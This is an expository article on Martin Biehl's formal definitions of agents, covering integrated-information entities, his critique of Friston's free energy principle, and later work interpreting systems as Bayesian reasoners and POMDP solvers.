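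One problem is that a pattern selected in one trajectory can also occur in another. Suppose both bits stay at 0 until the bottom bit alone flips at the last step. The partition with the lowest SLI, about −5.6 bits, separates the flipped cell from the other five. If the top bit flips instead, the best partition separates the last top cell from the other five. The two five-cell patterns agree at the first two steps and differ at the third, and both occur in the trajectory where every cell is 0. They therefore violate non-interpenetration, unless one adds a rule that a pattern counts as an entity only in the trajectories that select it.

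The other difficulty is with the constant trajectories, which are by far the most likely. Leaving such a trajectory whole gives an SLI of 0, while cutting it into its two rows, the next-best option, gives about 0.03 bits. Under the rule, the entire history would therefore be the only entity, with no environment to perceive. Ruling out the uncut trajectory would avoid this.

### An action that was only noise

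Biehl also found an extent action that he couldn't explain. Two ι-entities in the noisy universe are identical at the first step and have identical environments, but at the second step one occupies the bottom cell and the other the top cell. Since the whole universe starts in the same state in both cases, only noise can account for the difference. The entity-set was supposed to exclude this kind of event.

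Biehl considered four explanations. One was that the definition of action might be too weak, and should perhaps require the entity's present state to influence its next one. But if actions connect one step to the next, it is unclear why one should define entities first. Biehl had discussed with Nathaniel Virgo the alternative of starting from actions and letting entities emerge from them, but the thesis starts from entities.

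Alternatively, the definition of an ι-entity might be too weak to connect all of an entity's parts. Biehl thought this would be surprising, because testing every possible partition seems like a strict requirement.

It was also possible that nothing was wrong and the result was merely unintuitive, since CLI takes in all of a pattern's time steps at once and might connect them in subtle ways. But Biehl had argued that if the environments are the same, the difference must come either from the entity or from chance, and an explanation based on these subtle connections would need a third source.

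Finally, a definition of goal-directedness might solve the problem. The noisy event could still count as a kind of proto-action, but the entity would not be an agent because its actions served no goal. Biehl would then have to accept random events as actions, which he had wanted to avoid. He found none of the four explanations satisfactory.

The patterns x and y from the perception example help to locate the fault, though Biehl does not use them for this. If the top cell is 0 at the first step in both trajectories, x and y satisfy all four conditions for a value action. Yet the universe starts in the same state in both, and y occurs only if the top bit randomly jumps to 1. The pattern y is still an ι-entity, with a CLI of about 0.014 bits, because it does not specify the top cell at the first step. In about 99% of the cases where y occurs, that cell is 1 and no jump is needed. CLI depends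 on the pattern's overall probability, but the action takes place in one of the rare trajectories with a jump. This favours the explanation that Biehl found surprising, because a positive CLI does not guarantee that each step of an entity results from the one before.

### The 2017 conference paper

Biehl and Polani presented the definitions in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* at the European Conference on Artificial Life in Lyon in September 2017. The paper has the same four conditions for an action, construction of perception and results about the loop as the thesis. It gives both CLI and Beer's organisational closure as options for the entity-set.

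It leaves out the tests on the two small universes and the noise action, and mentions the problem of choosing among overlapping entities only in a footnote. Biehl and Polani still expected a useful entity-set to exclude completely independent events, but they now added that goal-directedness might help exclude them, since random events seem to be of little use for reaching a goal. They conceded that random number generators, which people use for particular purposes, might be a counterexample.

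The paper is also more explicit about observers. It describes actions as fundamentally unpredictable for any observer inside the system, unlike events that only some observers fail to predict. The definition is therefore compatible with accounts in which agency depends on the observer, such as the one Simon McGregor published the same year.

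## From finding agents to interpreting systems as agents: Biehl's work since 2017

After the thesis, Biehl moved to Araya, a company in Tokyo, and returned to the subject of goals. He first studied which goals one can give to agents that already exist. Later he asked when it makes sense to say that a system has beliefs and goals.

### Goals for a ready-made agent

Active inference is a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. In this theory, an agent perceives and acts by minimising a single quantity, variational free energy, which roughly measures how badly its model accounts for what it senses. The agent chooses actions by their expected free energy, and some publications gave the impression that no other objective would fit the theory.

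In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) tested this impression by rebuilding a 2015 version of active inference inside the perception-action loop. Their agent has a model of its environment with some unknown parameters. It uses its past actions and sensor readings to predict what is likely to happen after each possible sequence of future actions. An objective function then uses these predictions to score each sequence, and the agent favours sequences with high scores.

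Separating these steps let them replace the objective function without changing the rest. The alternatives they considered were intrinsic motivations, objectives that do not depend on an external reward.

| Objective | What the agent tries to maximise |
|---|---|
| Knowledge seeking | Information that future readings give about the model's unknown parameters |
| Predictive information | Information that earlier future readings give about later ones |
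| Empowerment | The empowerment it will have after its next few actions |
| Expected free energy, without outside preferences | The same information as in knowledge seeking, minus the uncertainty about readings that remains when the environment's state is known |

Empowerment, which the thesis had only mentioned, thus became a possible goal. Calculating it originally required complete knowledge of how the environment works, but here the agent can use what it has learned so far.

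The paper makes a good case that a method of inference does not determine a goal. But it could not fill the gap in the thesis, because it takes the agent, its sensors and its actions as given, and a designer chooses the objective.

### Friston's Markov blankets

In his 2013 paper "Life as we know it", Friston had also made the bolder proposal that agents emerge by themselves in physical systems. Biehl discussed this proposal in *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*.

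The proposal relies on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Friston divided the blanket into sensory states, which carry influences inwards, and active states, which carry them outwards.

He illustrated the idea with a simulation of 128 particles that affect each other only at close range. At each moment, he recorded which particles had come close to each other during the previous 256 seconds, and used this record to calculate how well connected each particle was. He took the eight best-connected particles as the inside of an organism, and the particles that had interacted with them as its blanket.

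Friston argued that the inside of such an organism would appear to infer what happens outside, and that its actions would appear to preserve its structure. Biehl noted that, if true, this would be a complete definition of an agent, including the goal-directedness that his own definition lacked. These organisms can also exchange particles and differ from one trajectory to another, as the thesis requires of entities.

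But Biehl objected that the number eight is arbitrary and that the method always finds exactly one entity because it always picks eight particles. He also objected that it doesn't explain what makes an organism the same one over time. If the connections in one group of particles weaken while those in another group strengthen, the inside can jump from the first group to the second, and the method would still treat the two as one organism. Biehl left the claims about inference and self-preservation as an open research question.

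### The critique of the free energy principle

Biehl examined the claim about inference with the physicist Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai of Araya. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), which the three wrote together, goes through Friston's 2013 argument step by step. The final version appeared in the journal *Entropy* in March 2021.

They first showed that Friston's papers define a Markov blanket in two different ways. In the 2013 paper, having a Markov blanket means that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the blanket. In later papers, it means that the inside and the outside are, in the long run, statistically independent once we know the state of the blanket.

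Neither definition implies the other. In one of their examples, with a single variable of each kind, the inside and the outside never affect each other directly. Yet when the blanket's state is held fixed, their numbers imply a correlation of about 0.15 between the two. This can happen because the blanket's present state does not record all the influences that passed through it earlier.

The next problem was the "free energy lemma", the step that is supposed to connect physics with inference. Let λ be the internal state, s the sensory state, a the active state and ψ the external state. According to the lemma, there is a belief q(ψ | λ) about the outside, encoded by the internal state, such that the internal and active states move so as to reduce

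F = −ln p(s, a, λ) + D

Here p is the system's long-run probability distribution. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the belief q is from the correct probabilities p(ψ | s, a, λ). D is zero only if the two are identical.

Friston argued that the slope of D with respect to a and λ must be zero. He concluded that D is at its minimum, and therefore that the belief is correct. But if the slope is zero everywhere, D is constant with respect to a and λ, and that constant can have any value. Biehl and his co-authors found an example in which D can be arbitrarily large, and others in which no suitable belief q exists. These counterexamples hold even for systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket.

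Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to the first version of the critique. They accepted some of its points but denied that any undermined the principle. They acknowledged that early papers had not stated the principle's conditions explicitly, and said that it applies only when the statistical blanket arises from a particular pattern of influences.

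They also argued that the size of D does not matter as long as D is constant, because adding a constant to F leaves its slopes unchanged. They granted that D is not guaranteed to be constant. In their version, beliefs depend on the average internal state for a given state of the blanket, so the system appears to make inferences only on average.

The argument about constants defends the claim about how the system moves better than it defends the claim about inference, since a belief that is always far from the correct one is a poor example of inference. The final version of the critique treats newer formulations, in which beliefs depend on the most likely internal state for a given blanket, as a different proposal that its counterexamples don't affect. But it also raises the difficulty that, because the blanket determines the most likely internal state, it is unclear why the beliefs should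 belong to the inside and not to the blanket.

Biehl and his co-authors found that a Markov blanket, as defined in these papers, is not enough to show that a system makes inferences. They did not claim to have refuted the general idea.

### Beliefs as an interpretation

Biehl then tried a different starting point with Nathaniel Virgo, who had hosted him in Tokyo during the PhD, and Simon McGregor of the University of Sussex. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), they took a system with inputs as given and asked which beliefs one can consistently attribute to it.

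The idea resembles the "intentional stance" of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Virgo and his co-authors instead require the attributed beliefs to change according to Bayes' theorem when the system receives an input.

An interpretation has two parts. The first is a model of how some hidden part of the world changes and how it produces the system's inputs. The second is an interpretation map, which assigns each physical state of the system a belief about the hidden part, expressed as a probability distribution.

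Take a simple device, invented here for illustration, with two states, ON and OFF. It goes to ON whenever it receives a 1 and to OFF whenever it receives a 0. Suppose we interpret it as keeping track of a door. In our model, the door is equally likely to be open or closed at each step, whatever it was before. The input is 1 for "open" and 0 for "closed", and it is correct 80% of the time. After a 1, Bayes' theorem gives

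P(open | 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

We can therefore map ON to a belief of 80% that the door is open and OFF to a belief of 20%. This interpretation is consistent because every input puts the device into the state that maps to the correct belief.

Now suppose the door never moves in our model. A second 1 in a row should then raise the belief from 80% to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. But the device stays in ON, which still stands for 80%, so the interpretation fails.

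In general, whenever an input s can take the system from state y to state y′, a consistent interpretation must satisfy

P(h′, s | y) = P(s | y) × P(h′ | y′)

Here h′ is the next hidden state, and all the probabilities belong to the interpretation. In the door example, P(open, 1 | y) is 0.4 and P(1 | y) is 0.5, so the belief assigned to ON must be 0.8.

A system with more memory can support beliefs that build up over time. One of the examples in the paper is a machine that receives +1 or −1 at each step and stores the running total k. We can interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that gives +1 three times out of four and one that gives −1 three times out of four. Its belief in the first coin should be 3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ), which is 50% at a total of 0, 75% at 1 and 90% at 2. (The formula printed in the paper is wrong, since its two probabilities add up to only 1/2.)

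Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the system. The beliefs can therefore be consistent but false, as they would be if the door did not exist or the inputs came from something else. Friston's approach, by contrast, derives the system's model from the actual environment.

The same system can also have several consistent interpretations. For example, if we assume the input about the door is correct 90% of the time, we can map ON to 90% instead. Virgo and his co-authors accept that their approach involves choosing an interpretation. This was a considerable change from the thesis, which had looked for a definition that did not depend on an observer's choice.

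Exact Bayesian updating is a strict requirement. If a system with finitely many states can go from any state to any other under every input, however rarely, its only consistent interpretations are trivial ones that assign the same belief to every state. This result applies to the thesis's noisy two-bit universe if we treat one bit as the system and the other as its input. The first bit can always flip or stay the same, so we cannot attribute any changing belief to it. Real physical systems are also noisy, but the authors expected that similar rules could be found for approximate inference.

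### Adding goals

A system that only updates beliefs is not an agent, as Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, pointed out. They added actions and goals using a standard type of decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of:

- a set of hidden states, which the decision-maker cannot see directly
- a set of actions
- a set of sensor values
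- the probabilities of the next hidden state and sensor value, given the present hidden state and action
- a reward for each combination of hidden state and action

The goal is to maximise the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. An optimal solution updates its belief about the hidden state by Bayes' theorem and maps each belief to the best action.

Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose output depends only on its present internal state. They say it can be interpreted as solving a decision problem if it has a consistent interpretation map for the hidden states and if, in every internal state, its output is the best action for the belief the map assigns to that state. They call the machine together with the decision problem an agent.

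The machine never receives the rewards, which need not exist physically. Like the hidden states, they are part of the interpretation. This finally gave Biehl a formal definition of having a goal, though it applies to a system under an interpretation.

The paper's example uses a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The problem has two hidden states, two actions and two sensor values. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which we interpret as its degree of belief that the hidden state is 1. The machine takes action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise.

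| Action | Hidden state 1 | Hidden state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 |

Biehl and Virgo call the numbers in this table rewards, but the machine's behaviour makes sense only if they are costs, as in Sondik's original paper. The expected cost is 8m − 4 for action 1 and 3m − 3 for action 2. If only the present step mattered, action 1 would be better whenever m was below 0.2. Taking future costs into account lowers this threshold to 0.1188.

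Suppose the machine starts at m = 0.5 and takes action 2. If it receives the sensor value 2, Bayes' theorem lowers m to 0.12. This is still just above the threshold, so the machine takes action 2 again. A second sensor value of 2 lowers m to about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1.

The definition also limits random actions, which were a problem in the thesis. If an input that the machine's model allows can lead at random to either of two states, both states must correspond to the same belief, and the machine must give the same output in both. Its output can therefore be random only after inputs that its model rules out. This doesn't explain the noise action in the thesis, because the definition doesn't apply to patterns that have not yet been separated from their environment.

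Biehl and Virgo's definition is easy to satisfy. For example, a lamp that is always on counts as solving the problem of keeping a lamp on. They presented the definition as one example of a formal definition of an agent, and did not claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals.

### Looking only at behaviour

Biehl's colleagues McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) have since taken the approach further in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They describe a system only by the probabilities of its outputs, given its earlier inputs and outputs, and no longer look at its internal states. Biehl is not an author, but the paper presents his work with Virgo and McGregor as part of the same research programme, on when one can treat a system "as if" it were an agent.

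They pair the system with an environment that includes a definition of success. The system behaves optimally if no other behaviour would give it a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

One of their results is that a system that behaves optimally will still do so after the next step, but for an updated version of the environment. The update takes account of the latest input and output, much as Bayesian belief updating does. It also assumes that the system has not succeeded yet, even if it has, because only the first success counts. Something like belief updating thus appears even though the theory assumes nothing about what is inside the system.

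Another result is that a system's behaviour is the only optimal behaviour for some environment and goal exactly when it is deterministic. Flipping a coin to choose between two outputs is never the only optimal behaviour, because if one output is better, the system should always choose it, and if they are equally good, always choosing the first would work just as well. Even the ticking of a clock, being deterministic, is uniquely optimal for some environment and goal.

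Real agents have limited memory and computing power, so McGregor and his co-authors also compare systems only with others that have the same limits. Under those limits, the only optimal behaviour can be random. Their example comes from a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who has to take the correct exit but cannot remember how many exits they have passed. The driver must therefore treat every exit the same way, and choosing at random can be better than always turning off or always driving on.

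McGregor and his co-authors conclude that their work casts doubt on whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents even in principle. If every clock has a goal that fits it perfectly, we cannot use the existence of a fitting goal to tell when a bacterium has emerged in the thesis's imagined beaker.

### What became of the entities

The later papers leave aside the thesis's main problem, which is how to find an agent. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that one may first have to define an individual or its boundary, but they assume a machine with inputs and outputs. Biehl had refused to make this kind of assumption in his thesis.

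Both the 2021 paper on beliefs and the 2022 paper on goals cite the 2016 conference paper on entities, not the thesis. They mention it as an attempt to identify which part of a system is the agent, but neither uses ι-entities, CLI or entity-sets. Since Biehl is an author of both papers, these citations show how he related his earlier work to them, not that it influenced others.

The papers also resemble the thesis in ways they do not trace to it. For example, an interpretation map can assign the same belief to several internal states, much as the thesis's definition of perception groups environment states. But grouping states is a common technique, so the similarity does not show that one idea came from the other.

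The critique of Friston has better-documented citations outside Biehl's own work. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) cites it, as does *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), an attempt to connect the free energy principle with integrated information theory.
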